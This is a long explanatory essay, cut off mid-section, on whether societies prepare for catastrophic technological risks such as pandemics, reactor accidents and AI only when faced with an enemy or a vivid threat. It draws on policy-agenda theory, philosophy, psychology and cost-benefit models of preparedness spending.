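# Do societies need a salient threat to prepare for catastrophic technological risks?

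## What the question asks

Catastrophic technological risks are dangers from human technology that could kill very large numbers of people, such as a reactor accident, an engineered pathogen or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Governments can spend money and write rules to guard against these dangers in advance, but they do so unevenly. Some strategists, psychologists and writers on AI governance say this is because people prepare for a distant catastrophe only when they face an enemy or a vivid danger. Others point to safety programmes that began without either, and to disasters after which little changed.

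Suppose engineers tell a government that a terrorist attack and a corroded valve are equally likely to release gas from a chemical plant beside a town, and that either release would kill the same number of people. The government pays for guards and cameras but puts off fixing the valve until a later budget. If the two remedies cost the same and work equally well, the number of lives at stake cannot explain the choice.

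American budgets after the attacks of September 11, 2001 roughly fit this pattern. The attacks killed 2,977 people, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Coronavirus may upend U.S. national security priorities*. More than 4,500 Americans die at work every year, according to *Boston, West, Newtown*, an opinion piece in The Nation. The Stimson Center's *First Full Accounting of US Counterterrorism Finds US has Spent $2.8 Trillion* (2018) puts counterterrorism spending at $2.8 trillion from 2002 to 2017, with annual spending reaching $175 billion in 2017, about eleven times the 2001 level. Federal money for state, local and tribal public health preparedness fell by more than a quarter, from $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, according to KFF Health News' *How the US Invested in the War on Terrorism*. The two budgets moved in opposite directions, although their sizes are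 not directly comparable. The Stimson total includes the wars in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, as the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2018) points out, while the health figure covers only support for preparedness below the federal level.

The cause of the difference is still unclear. The September 11 attackers were enemies, but their attack was also sudden and visible to everyone, and many people expected another. Sunstein (2007), in *On the Divergent American Reactions to Terrorism and Climate Change*, compared terrorism with climate change, which has no enemy behind it. He argued that the reactions differed because Americans believed action against terrorism would bring benefits soon at an acceptable cost, but did not believe this of action on the climate. He expected them to support strong climate measures if the costs seemed low, or if new information, perhaps from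 a salient incident, made the benefits seem large and near. On this account, a danger without an enemy can still attract funding.

### Terms

An adversary is an actor who intends harm and adapts to the defence, such as a hostile state or a terrorist group. The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010) defines an adversary by conduct and intent. It covers adaptation separately under "adaptive risk", which concerns threats from people who can change their behaviour in reaction to protective measures. A terrorist who encounters a new fence can wait, choose another target, bring more resources or change the method of attack. This affects how analysts measure a defence. An analyst can estimate what a flood would do to an unprotected town by imagining the levees gone and the river unchanged. DHS warns that this method works poorly for terrorism because it leaves out how intelligent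 attackers would respond once the guards had gone.

An actorless threat is a danger with no adversary behind it, such as a natural pandemic, a reactor accident or an asteroid. An essay in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, applied the phrase to pandemic disease and climate change, and argued that American security strategy is poorly suited to such threats because it exists to identify, deter or coerce armed actors. Some dangers are harder to classify. A pathogen can escape from a laboratory through a worker's error or be stolen, and the same vaccine stockpile helps in both cases. An AI system that works around its safeguards would adapt as an adversary does, even if no human intended the harm.

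A salient threat is a danger that holds the attention of the public or of decision-makers. It need not involve an adversary. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, uses a definition of "threat" that includes natural occurrences. Salience is also distinct from size, since a large danger may get less attention than a small one.

Preparedness investment means money, rules or effort that a society commits before a catastrophe to prevent it or limit its harm. Under-preparation means investing less than the expected harm averted would justify. For a rough sense of scale, Institute for Progress' *Preventing Pandemics Requires Funding* (2022) estimated that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. One such pandemic a century would cost $160 billion a year on average, while a White House plan proposed $65 billion over ten years. The $160 billion is an upper limit on justified spending, because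 spending that much would break even only if it prevented the whole loss.

### Three claims and their tests

People who say that societies "need" a threat may mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

The necessity claim is that no society makes a lasting investment in preparedness unless a salient threat comes first. One clear case of a lasting programme that began with neither an enemy nor a disaster would refute it. Defenders can reply that somebody must have noticed the danger for the programme to exist. But if the concern of a few engineers counts as salience, the claim is true by definition and explains nothing. A fair test is whether the danger held the attention of the public or senior officials before specialists brought them a proposal.

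The sufficiency claim is that societies prepare whenever a salient threat appears. A single disaster that everyone noticed and no government acted on would refute it. Few writers defend so strong a claim. The disaster-reform hypothesis is weaker, namely that severe or frequent disasters cause governments to improve their risk policy. Testing it requires statistics on many disasters.

The prediction claim is that, of two risks with the same expected harm, the one without an adversary will attract less investment. The Just Security essay makes a version of this argument. It argues that if North Korea or the Islamic State had killed over 200,000 Americans, the country would have had a strategy, backed by its whole military, to punish the killers and deter others. A commentary from the Center for Global Development similarly criticizes a long-standing preference for countering potential violence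 over present, nonviolent dangers. A single case can neither prove nor refute such a tendency, so a test needs estimates of expected harm and investment for many risks. It also has to allow for other differences, such as how recently the danger struck and how much it costs a government to reduce it.

A well-funded programme against a threat with no adversary would show that preparation does not require an adversary. Even if other things can also attract money, the presence of an adversary might still predict preparation, because threats without one might receive less funding on average.

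The table sorts four preparedness efforts by whether they had an adversary in view and whether a vivid event came shortly before them.

| | A vivid event came first | No vivid event came first |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | US counterterrorism after September 11, 2001 | Swiss civil-defence shelters against nuclear war |
| No adversary | US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill | US guidelines of 1976 on recombinant DNA research, which joins genes from different organisms |

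Classifying a case takes judgement. Switzerland built its nuclear shelters without having suffered a nuclear attack, but the Cold War kept the danger in view for decades, so a threat can be salient without any event. The recombinant DNA guidelines bear most directly on the claim that a salient threat is necessary. The table can't be used to test whether a salient threat is sufficient, because it includes only cases in which somebody prepared. That test requires cases in which an enemy or disaster led nobody to prepare.

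### Policy windows and focusing events

The most widely used account of how problems reach a government's agenda is John Kingdon's, from his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon, a political scientist, described three streams that run through a political system simultaneously and largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention, which they learn about from statistics, reviews of existing programmes or a crisis. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals and test whether they are feasible. The politics stream consists of elections, interest groups and the national mood. When the three meet, they open a policy window, a short period in which policy can change. Hudson's *Policy Windows* reproduces Kingdon's comparison with space flight, where a mission that misses its launch window must wait for the next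 alignment. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that a solution may have to exist before the attention arrives, since attention often jumps to another problem before anyone can design one. They write that most windows close unused. Even an open window may only put a problem on the agenda. Signé's *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (2026) reviews later versions of the theory that add a second stage, in which party dynamics and veto powers decide whether a proposal becomes policy. If Kingdon is right, a vivid danger cannot be sufficient to change policy, because it supplies only one of the three streams. His account does not make a disaster necessary either, because a worsening statistic can also open a window.

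Kingdon called the sudden push that brings a problem to notice a focusing event, and he applied the term loosely to disasters, powerful symbols and a policymaker's own experiences. Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, narrowed it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarizes his definition of a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare, and that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm is or could be concentrated on a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. The part about future harm overlaps with the idea of a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that reveals the possibility of a much worse one. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get or what will come of it. In *Focusing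 Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he marked as work in progress, he added that an event does not guarantee any change. It may break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create new policy by itself. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which single events tend not to open policy windows, while repeated experience of the same problem does.

Specialists disagree about which events count as focusing events. The abstract of *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* calls the COVID-19 pandemic a prime example of a massive focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic dominated the agendas of Congress and the media, but concluded that it did not meet the classic definition because it was neither sudden nor confined to one area, and experts had expected something like it. Researchers could reach different conclusions about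 how often focusing events lead to reform, depending on whether they count COVID-19.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Well-known cases make a vivid threat look both more sufficient and more necessary for reform than it is, because people forget the disasters that changed little and the safety programmes that began without one. Suppose that ten of a hundred severe accidents led to lasting reform. A historian who studies only those ten reforms will find an accident behind each and may conclude that accidents bring reform, even though the other ninety accidents led to none that lasted. Suppose also that thirty other safety programmes began quietly, with no accident behind them. An accident then preceded only ten of the forty programmes, but readers who know just the famous ten would think that every programme needed an accident.

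Researchers can avoid the first bias by choosing the events before looking at what followed. Birkland did this in *After Disaster* with earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and examined failures as well as successes. This design cannot detect programmes that began without an event, so it cannot test the necessity claim. Timing is also a problem, because almost any programme has some disaster in the decades before it, and a researcher who sets no limit on the gap can almost always find a disaster to credit. In his earlier work Birkland looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, though he later noted that some effects fade much sooner and others take much longer.

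Even a clear response may leave people no safer. Budgets show what a society cared about, but they are only indirect evidence of how well it protected itself. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster is not evidence that policymakers learned anything, since many such laws only give existing institutions more money without any review of how well they work. Counterterrorism has this problem on a large scale. The Stimson researchers found the spending so poorly defined and tracked that they thought it difficult to judge whether it had improved security. A member of their working group wrote in Just Security's *The Unknown Cost of America’s Counterterrorism Efforts* that the report raised deeper questions about what counts as counterterrorism and whether the funding matched the strategy.

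A prevented catastrophe also leaves no trace. The Stimson study, as quoted in The Independent's *US spent $2.8tn on counterterrorism*, put deaths from jihadist attacks in the United States at about six a year from 2001 to 2016, against more than 20,000 deaths from opioid overdoses in 2016 alone. The count of six must leave out September 11 itself. Readers could take so few deaths as evidence that the budget was wildly excessive or that it worked. Oona Hathaway argued for moving money from counterterrorism to global health in Just Security's *COVID-19 Shows How the U.S. Got National Security Wrong*. She conceded that the spending may have suppressed attacks, though she saw no large fall in terrorism deaths after 2001. Prevention is at least as hard to judge for accidents. If the government in the opening example replaces the corroded valve and no gas escapes, nobody can tell from that one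 plant whether the old valve would have held. Finding out requires records from many similar plants, including some that kept their old valves.

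## Arguments for and against needing an enemy or a vivid threat

Because the historical record is hard to interpret, much of the case for needing an enemy rests on general arguments from military theory, philosophy, psychology and the study of security policy. Several of these arguments prove less than their supporters want.

### Does strategy need an opponent?

One argument starts from the meaning of the word "strategy". Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War* (1832), held that a commander differs from a craftsman because the commander's material fights back. A carpenter works on lifeless wood, while a commander directs his will at something alive that reacts. Gray (2009), in *Schools for Strategy*, quotes a formula from Clausewitz that depends on this difference. To overcome an enemy, a commander must match his effort to the enemy's power of resistance, which is the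 product of two factors:

resistance = total means × strength of will

The formula that measures resistance as means multiplied by will makes sense only for opponents. A planner can mostly count an enemy's means, such as troops and guns, but can only estimate its will from the strength of its motive. Because the factors multiply, a large army with no will to fight offers no resistance. The formula would absurdly give the same result for a flood, which has enormous force but no will.

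Colin Gray, a close follower of Clausewitz who advised the American and British governments on defence, defined military strategy as the use of force, and of the threat of force, for the ends of policy. He held that a state can achieve its purpose only by gaining some control over a rival or enemy. On this view, a state without a rival would have no use for strategy. Lawrence Freedman, a professor of war studies, similarly distinguished strategy from long-term planning in a Prospect interview, *The art of creating power* (2013). He said a strategist deals with "other wilful human beings", whose moves upset the plan. These definitions matter for preparedness only if societies need a strategy in this sense to prepare well, which is doubtful.

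Richard Rumelt, who taught business strategy at the University of California, Los Angeles, defined strategy more widely in *Good Strategy/Bad Strategy* (2011), as "a cohesive response to an important challenge". The challenge can be an enemy, as in his first example, Admiral Nelson at Trafalgar, who sent two columns of ships through the line of a larger fleet to break it up. But it can also be a fact of physics. In *The Crux*, Rumelt gave the example of reusable rockets. The heat of re-entry destroys key parts of a rocket, which makes every launch expensive. Elon Musk reasoned that fuel costs less than rockets, so a rocket could carry extra fuel, slow itself down with its engines and land on its tail. His company SpaceX first did this on an orbital launch in 2015. By 2018 it could put a pound into low orbit at about one twenty-third of the space shuttle's cost, according to McKinsey Quarterly's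 *Getting strategy wrong*. SpaceX had commercial rivals, but the heat, unlike an enemy, did not adapt to what the engineers did.

The two sides are closer than their definitions suggest. The McKinsey Quarterly article, which sets out Rumelt's view, describes strategy as a way of dealing with a difficult challenge, "especially that of competing with a clever opponent", so an opponent is typical but not required. Gray wrote that someone who can think strategically can do so about anything. He also granted that scholars' definitions are arbitrary and should be judged by their usefulness. Agreeing on a definition would not settle whether a government will repair its gas valves. An engineer who inspects them on a schedule and replaces the worst has prepared for a leak, whether or not Gray would have called the schedule a strategy.

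An opponent gives planners one advantage, a standard for how much preparation is enough. As Gray observed, a strategy only has to be good enough to compete with the enemy's. A government whose rival has 500 missiles can plan against that number, but it has no comparable figure for the hospital beds that the next pandemic will require. Pandemic planners have to choose a standard themselves, and others can argue that it is too strict.

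Those arguments also involve people who can choose to resist. A flood has no will, but preparing for one can meet opposition from a landowner who refuses to give up a field for a levee or a ministry that wants the same money for roads. The Reviews in History review of *Strategy* describes Freedman as asking strategists to allow for people who may disrupt a plan because their interests are opposed. Preparing for an actorless threat can therefore require strategy even in Freedman's sense, because the opponents may be within the society itself.

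### Enemies as a source of discipline

The philosopher William James was a pacifist, but in *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910) he argued that war had so far been the only force able to discipline a whole community. He wrote that "war taxes are the only ones men never hesitate to pay". He believed that people had inherited a taste for fighting, and that describing war's horrors would not put them off it because the horror was part of the attraction. He also thought war had taught courage, obedience and the surrender of private interest, which every lasting state would need. Until somebody organised an equivalent, he expected war to "have its way".

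As an equivalent to war, James proposed conscripting all young people for some years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would work in coal mines, on freight trains and on fishing boats in December, build roads and wash dishes. James thought that pride in serving the community, and shame at failing it, could move people as strongly as an enemy did. He pointed to priests and doctors, who learn devotion to a service without any war. He considered fear a great stimulus, but not the only one. James therefore accepted a version of the necessity claim for the past but not for the future.

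James was writing about civic character, and his scheme would do little directly to prepare a society for catastrophe. A year of dishwashing might toughen a rich man's son, but it would not protect anyone from an epidemic. The scheme also depends on some of the willingness to sacrifice that it is meant to create, which a country without an enemy supposedly lacks. James acknowledged that the public would have to demand the scheme, but he thought skilful propaganda and leaders who seized their chances could eventually create that demand. *A Call to Arms?*, a scholarly reading of his essay, finds that he left open what sort of political unity could develop without the threat of attack.

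James's premise about taxes also fits recent history poorly. The United States cut income taxes in 2003, the year it invaded Iraq, and paid for the war largely by borrowing. Most rich countries now spend far more on pensions and health care than on their armed forces. A defender could answer that pensions and health care go to living voters, while protection against a rare catastrophe may never produce a visible benefit. That is a fair answer, but the obstacle is then the lack of a visible benefit, which a country could face with or without an enemy.

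Relying on enemies can also lead to war. Roland observes in *Introduction to The Moral Equivalent of War* that governments have often had to go to war to make a threat credible, or have provoked attacks and stumbled into wars nobody wanted. James gave the example of 1898, when American newspapers printed the word "war" in letters three inches high for three months, and President McKinley gave way to the public's eagerness to fight Spain. A society that could prepare only against enemies would risk war whenever it wanted to prepare.

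Near the end of his essay, James quoted the novelist H. G. Wells, who wrote that rifles and battleships had improved beyond recognition in fifty years, while houses were almost as badly heated and ventilated as in 1858. Wells attributed the difference to organisation, since the improvement of houses had been left to traders. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor theorises that insecurity itself speeds up technology, which he calls "creative insecurity".

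According to Georgia Tech, where he taught, Taylor reasons that new technology creates winners and losers, and that the losers use politics to slow it down. A foreign threat counteracts this resistance, because a country in danger has to secure strategic imports or make the goods at home. He therefore expects more innovation where external threats outweigh domestic tensions. His book *The Politics of Innovation* argues that this balance matters more than a country's institutions or policies. Even in Taylor's theory, then, a threat is not sufficient for innovation, because domestic tensions may outweigh even a serious one.

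In *Mark Zachary Taylor IGL2018 Dinner keynote*, Taylor (2018) ranked international conflict in five steps, from no military action through threats, displays and uses of force to war, and compared these with national innovation rates from 1975 to 1995. Higher levels of conflict went with higher rates of innovation. The scale of his chart ends at a correlation of 0.35, and a correlation of that size would account for only about 12 per cent of the variation (0.35 squared). He also compared countries in detail, and found that Israel and Taiwan achieved high rates of innovation while Ireland and Mexico did less well. According to a review of his book under the same title, *The Politics of Innovation* (2017), Taylor regards these cases as checks on whether the theory is plausible, not as definitive tests.

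The causation behind such a correlation could also run the other way, since a technologically advanced state has more force to display. More importantly for preparedness, a frightened country is likely to invest in what helps against the enemy it fears, so it may build excellent radar and neglect its hospitals. Taylor's point about losers does apply to safety. The owner of a chemical plant who has to pay for new valves loses from a safety rule and will resist it unless something overrides the objection. Taylor's theory suggests that an enemy can override such resistance when the issue is weapons or strategic industries, but it gives no reason to think that only an enemy can override resistance to safety rules.

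### What alarms people

In a 2006 newspaper essay, *If only gay sex caused global warming*, the Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that the human brain evolved when lives were short and other people were the greatest danger. It therefore responds strongly to harm that is intended, offends people's moral feelings (hence the essay's title), is close in time, or develops fast enough to notice. Climate change has none of these features, so in Gilbert's view it fails to alarm people. To show the effect of intention, he compared anthrax with influenza. People worry more about anthrax because they associate it with an attacker, even though it kills almost nobody in an ordinary year and influenza kills hundreds of thousands.

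A threat can have some of the four features without the others. A reactor explosion happens suddenly with no enemy behind it, and a spy who intends harm may take years to do it. If Gilbert is right, a threat without an enemy can still cause alarm when it is fast or close. His argument supports the prediction claim, because a danger without an enemy lacks one of the triggers, but it does not show that an enemy is necessary.

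Cullen Hendrix and Morgan Bazilian, who study security and energy policy, attribute the neglect of climate change and disease to the slowness of these threats as well as the lack of an enemy. In their Just Security essay on actorless threats, they argue that the worst dangers of both have not come as transfixing events like Pearl Harbor or September 11. They compare them with obesity and the underfunding of Social Security, the American public pension system, which do their damage through many small harms. The comparison fits climate change better than COVID-19. In *Actorless Threats*, Bazilian, Goldthau and Westphal (2021) later contrasted the pandemic, which had moved through the world's population in weeks and months, with sea ice and droughts, which change over decades. Slowness may help explain why countries had prepared so little for a pandemic, but it cannot explain why they handled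 a fast one badly once it had begun.

Preparation may also depend on things other than alarm. Sunstein argued that Americans resisted climate policy because they expected high costs and distant benefits, which explains the same behaviour without a special alarm for enemies. Some safety decisions also don't depend on public feeling. An insurer can raise the premium on a house in a flood plain, and an inspector can close an unsafe bridge, even if most of the town isn't worried. Gilbert allowed that people can act on dangers they only foresee, but he described this ability as a recent addition to the brain that was still being tested. A society could compensate for its citizens' weak foresight by giving the job to specialists. The evolutionary story is also difficult to check, since early humans died of infections as well as violence, and people today recoil from rotten food although nobody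 intends it to harm them. Experiments that change only the cause of a danger offer a better test.

### Frightening ourselves on purpose

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought people needed fear and should produce it deliberately. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that modern technology can cause harm so large and so far in the future that no experience shows what it would be like. He also believed that people recognise evil more easily than good, and often learn what they value only when they see it in danger. A town may take its river for granted, for example, until somebody describes it poisoned. Jonas therefore proposed a "heuristics of fear", in which people picture the worst long-range effects of their technology to discover what they must protect.

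Under Jonas's method, people have a duty to form an idea of technology's distant effects and a second duty to summon a feeling that fits the idea, because the fate of strangers who do not yet exist does not frighten anyone by itself. When forecasts conflict and humanity's survival is at stake, Jonas wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the bad forecast than to the good one. Like those who think societies need a vivid threat, he believed people can learn from fear, but he thought they could feel it without waiting for an enemy or a disaster.

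A real accident is harder to ignore or dispute than an imagined one. When gas escapes from a plant, everyone in the town learns of it within hours, including people who had no interest in plant safety. There are identifiable victims, and investigators can take the valve apart to find out why it failed. An imagined leak has only the causes its author gave it. A sceptic can reject its probability or accuse the author of inventing the danger to win funding, and there is no physical evidence to settle the dispute. However, imagined threats can include disasters that nobody would survive to investigate, and they can prompt preparation before anyone is hurt.

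The test for the necessity claim is whether the danger held the attention of the public or senior officials before the programme began. A programme counts against the claim if a few engineers worked through a scenario and persuaded a ministry to act on a danger that had not held such attention. It fits the claim if a film or a president's speech had already made the threat salient, even if no disaster had occurred.

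Jonas's method does not tell people which frightening picture to act on. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objected to strong rules of precaution because every option carries dangers, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that bans research on dangerous viruses may lack a vaccine later. Someone has to estimate how likely each outcome is, and fear does not supply the estimate. Jonas could reply that his rule applies only where survival is at stake, but people can imagine threats to survival from either choice.

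Jonas also leaves a gap between duty and motive. He said that the right feeling would not arise unaided, so many people may never have it. He expected that if a prophecy of doom prevented the doom, critics would mock the prophets because nothing had happened. He thought this would be very unjust, but an official who wants to be re-elected still has reason to fear such mockery for acting on a warning.

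### Institutions built to deter armed actors

The central argument of Hendrix and Bazilian's *An Age of Actorless Threats* (2020) is that public fear is only part of the problem if the agencies that should respond are focused on other threats. Nuclear missiles, special forces, and other tools meant for use against armed actors cannot stop a virus. The agencies that know about pollution or forest fires, such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of the Interior, seldom take part in discussions of security. Hendrix and Bazilian conclude that a government with this structure will neglect threats that have no actor, even when they kill more people than a war. Bazilian and colleagues add that a local council facing a wildfire lacks the staffed and funded chain of command that an army has in combat.

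Patrick (2020), in *COVID-19 and Climate Change Will Change the Definition of National Security*, calls the same dangers "threats without a threatener" and gives an example of their neglect. After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security within the National Security Council, the body that coordinates security policy for the president. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished it and left pandemics to the health department, which according to Patrick had little power to coordinate other agencies. The episode only partly supports the argument, because it shows that a security institution can take on a threat with no enemy behind it. But the council did so after a frightening epidemic, and the directorate lasted only a few years.

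The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *COVID-19 and Pandemics* (2020) sets out, and then criticises, the reply of realist scholars, who see states as the main actors in world politics and other states as the main danger. They argue that Russia and China act against American interests every day, and analysts can count their tanks and submarines, whereas a pandemic is only a possibility until it starts. In their view, money or power spent on other goals is no longer available for a state's core security. Pandemics and climate change also require many states to act together, so a state that pays while its rivals do not may get little in return. Patrick also reports that in the 1990s supporters of "human security" stretched the idea of security to cover food, health, the environment and much else, and critics complained that this mixed military security with quite different problems.

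The realists' case is stronger if they add that weapons can deter rivals but not viruses. Suppose $1 billion of weapons lowers the yearly chance of an attack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the attack would do $200 billion of damage. The weapons then prevent an expected $2 billion of damage a year. If a vaccine stockpile at the same price would save only $1 billion, a government that buys the weapons first is choosing the better investment rather than under-preparing for disease. Unequal spending on rivals and pandemics is therefore not enough to show a bias.

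The same calculation can count against the realists. Military danger is easier to measure because analysts can count tanks, but that doesn't make it larger. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, COVID-19 had killed more than 130,000 Americans by early July 2020, more than all the country's wars since 1945 combined. The argument about joint action is also weaker for preparedness than for prevention. A country may be unable to stop a virus from emerging abroad on its own, but its stockpiled masks protect its nurses whatever its rivals do.

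Hendrix and Bazilian's argument also has a gap, because low attention from soldiers and diplomats does not prove that society as a whole invests too little. Health ministries and fire services may be doing the work. Hendrix and Bazilian want these agencies to join security discussions, but they warn that treating climate change and disease mainly as security problems has risks.

### Disasters that allow no second attempt

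Jonas observed that evolution takes small steps and can tolerate mistakes, while technology takes large steps. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have made a similar idea central to the study of existential risks. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined these as risks that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He pointed out that societies usually handle danger by trial and error, limiting the damage when something goes wrong and doing better next time. An existential catastrophe leaves no survivors or no way to recover, so nobody can use its lessons and protection has to be in place before the first one. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord added that there will never be a precedent to learn from, because people who can still protect their future cannot have had such a catastrophe.

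Waiting for a disaster before preparing can work only if people survive the first one. Suppose a river floods a town once every twenty years on average, and each flood kills a hundred people. If the town builds a perfect levee after the first flood, a hundred people die, but the town can still expect to avoid about four of the five floods expected in a century. If the first flood would kill everyone, a town that waits for it gets no benefit from the levee.

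This makes waiting unacceptable as a policy, but it does not show that people will act without a disaster. People do not always do what they ought to do. A patient may keep smoking even after a doctor proves that he must stop before his first heart attack. Bostrom suspected that people would find it hard to take existential risks seriously because they had never witnessed an existential disaster, and that their collective fear did not match the size of the danger. If his argument and the necessity claim both hold, the only disaster that would move people to act might be one that they could not survive.

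That conclusion assumes that societies cannot learn from smaller disasters. Trial and error is impossible with extinction, but it may be possible with lesser failures that have the same causes. If an engineered virus escapes from a laboratory and kills ten people, investigators can learn how it got out, and regulators can tighten the rules for laboratories that hold more dangerous ones. Writers on AI disagree over whether such warning shots will come in time and whether anyone will heed them. A government that waits for one accepts the deaths it causes. It also assumes that a small failure will come before a large one, and that officials will recognise what the small one reveals.

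## Models of why societies under-prepare

Economists use cost-benefit analysis to judge whether a government has under-prepared. By this standard, a government should keep adding protective measures as long as each one averts more expected loss than it costs. Suppose a yearly inspection of a chemical plant costs $3 million and lowers that year's chance of a $500 million gas leak by 1 percentage point. The inspection averts an expected loss of $5 million (1 per cent of $500 million), so it is worth adding. A second inspection at the same price that lowers the chance by only another half a point would avert $2.5 million, which is less than it costs.

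### How much spending the benchmark justifies

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that, by this test, the United States spends far too little on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their chapter appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection on the view that improving the long-term future is one of the main moral priorities of our time, but their argument does not depend on that view. They based it on the interests of people alive now because they thought most citizens would refuse to make extreme sacrifices for future generations.

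They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. None has happened, so they rely on published estimates, mainly Toby Ord's, instead of past frequencies. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least 17 per cent for the century, or about 1.85 per cent for a decade. On these estimates, an American alive today would have about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

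They recommend measures that include developing prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, funding research on AI safety, and taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five of every nine people, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.

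Shulman and Thornley valued those lives at $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for the "value of a statistical life". Agencies derive such values from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to save an average of one life. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assumed that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting the benefit by 7 per cent a year reduces it to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans alive today, which is still more than the cost.

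The reduction of 0.1 points is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Because the benefit is proportional to the reduction, the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points on their cautious assumptions. Someone who expects only half the claimed reduction could therefore reject the programme by the same arithmetic. The break-even point is lower on other reasonable assumptions, falling to about 0.025 points with the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent. Shulman and Thornley also consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction.

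Their case for the pandemic measures is stronger because it can draw on an actual event, COVID-19. With the cost of COVID-19 again put at $16 trillion, cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth $32 billion a year. They project that the measures would cost less than that.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. He starts from a willingness to pay $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. If the danger comes within the next two decades, this could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he modelled, at least 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States,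 that is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026). In some scenarios the figure exceeds 20 per cent of GDP, and the range is too wide for any exact sum to be reliable.

### Misjudged odds and losses that fall abroad

These calculations do not explain why a government would fall short of the benchmark. An invented example can separate two possible causes. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would cost the world $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. A safety programme would cut the risk by a tenth. It is worth up to $1 billion a year to the world as a whole. What a country will pay for it is

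willingness to pay = perceived probability × share of the risk removed × loss the country bears

Suppose a programme to reduce a catastrophic risk is worth $1 billion worldwide. If one country would bear the whole loss but its people perceive only a tenth of the true probability, it will pay $100 million. If they perceive the probability correctly but their country would bear only a fifth of the loss, it will pay $200 million, because the other $800 million of benefit goes to foreigners. A country with both problems will pay $20 million, a fiftieth of the programme's value.

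| | The country counts the whole loss | The country bears a fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| People perceive the true probability | $1 billion | $200 million |
| People perceive a tenth of it | $100 million | $20 million |

A vivid threat can correct people's estimate of the probability. The country will then raise its spending from $20 million to $200 million, but it still has no selfish reason to pay the remaining $800 million. Fear could get it to pay the full $1 billion only if people came to believe that the disaster was five times as likely as it is, and the country would cut the budget again as soon as they calmed down.

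Countries can solve the problem of shared losses by splitting the cost of prevention. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. By their cautious estimates, this is too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition that split the bill would benefit. Each member would gain even more if the others paid and it did not, so somebody has to negotiate and enforce the agreement.

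An adversary could increase what a country will spend on defence even without causing alarm. If an enemy aims a $10 trillion attack at one country, that country bears nearly the whole loss and will pay close to $1 billion for defences, compared with $200 million for a danger that every country shared. Some of the extra spending on defence against enemies may therefore reflect who would suffer the harm rather than fear of hostile intent. This reasoning fits a missile better than a stolen pathogen, which would spread to other countries as easily as a natural one. An adversary could also reduce spending by adapting. If the attacker switches to an unguarded target, so that the new defences remove only a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, their maximum value to the country falls to $500 million.

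### Voters who suspect waste

Voters may refuse to reward prevention even when they judge the danger correctly and would bear the whole loss. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) formally models elections in which prevention costs money immediately but pays off only over time. Voters in the model do not know politicians' motives, though the politicians do. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing course alone, voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more. Gailmard and Patty stress that these voters are fully rational.

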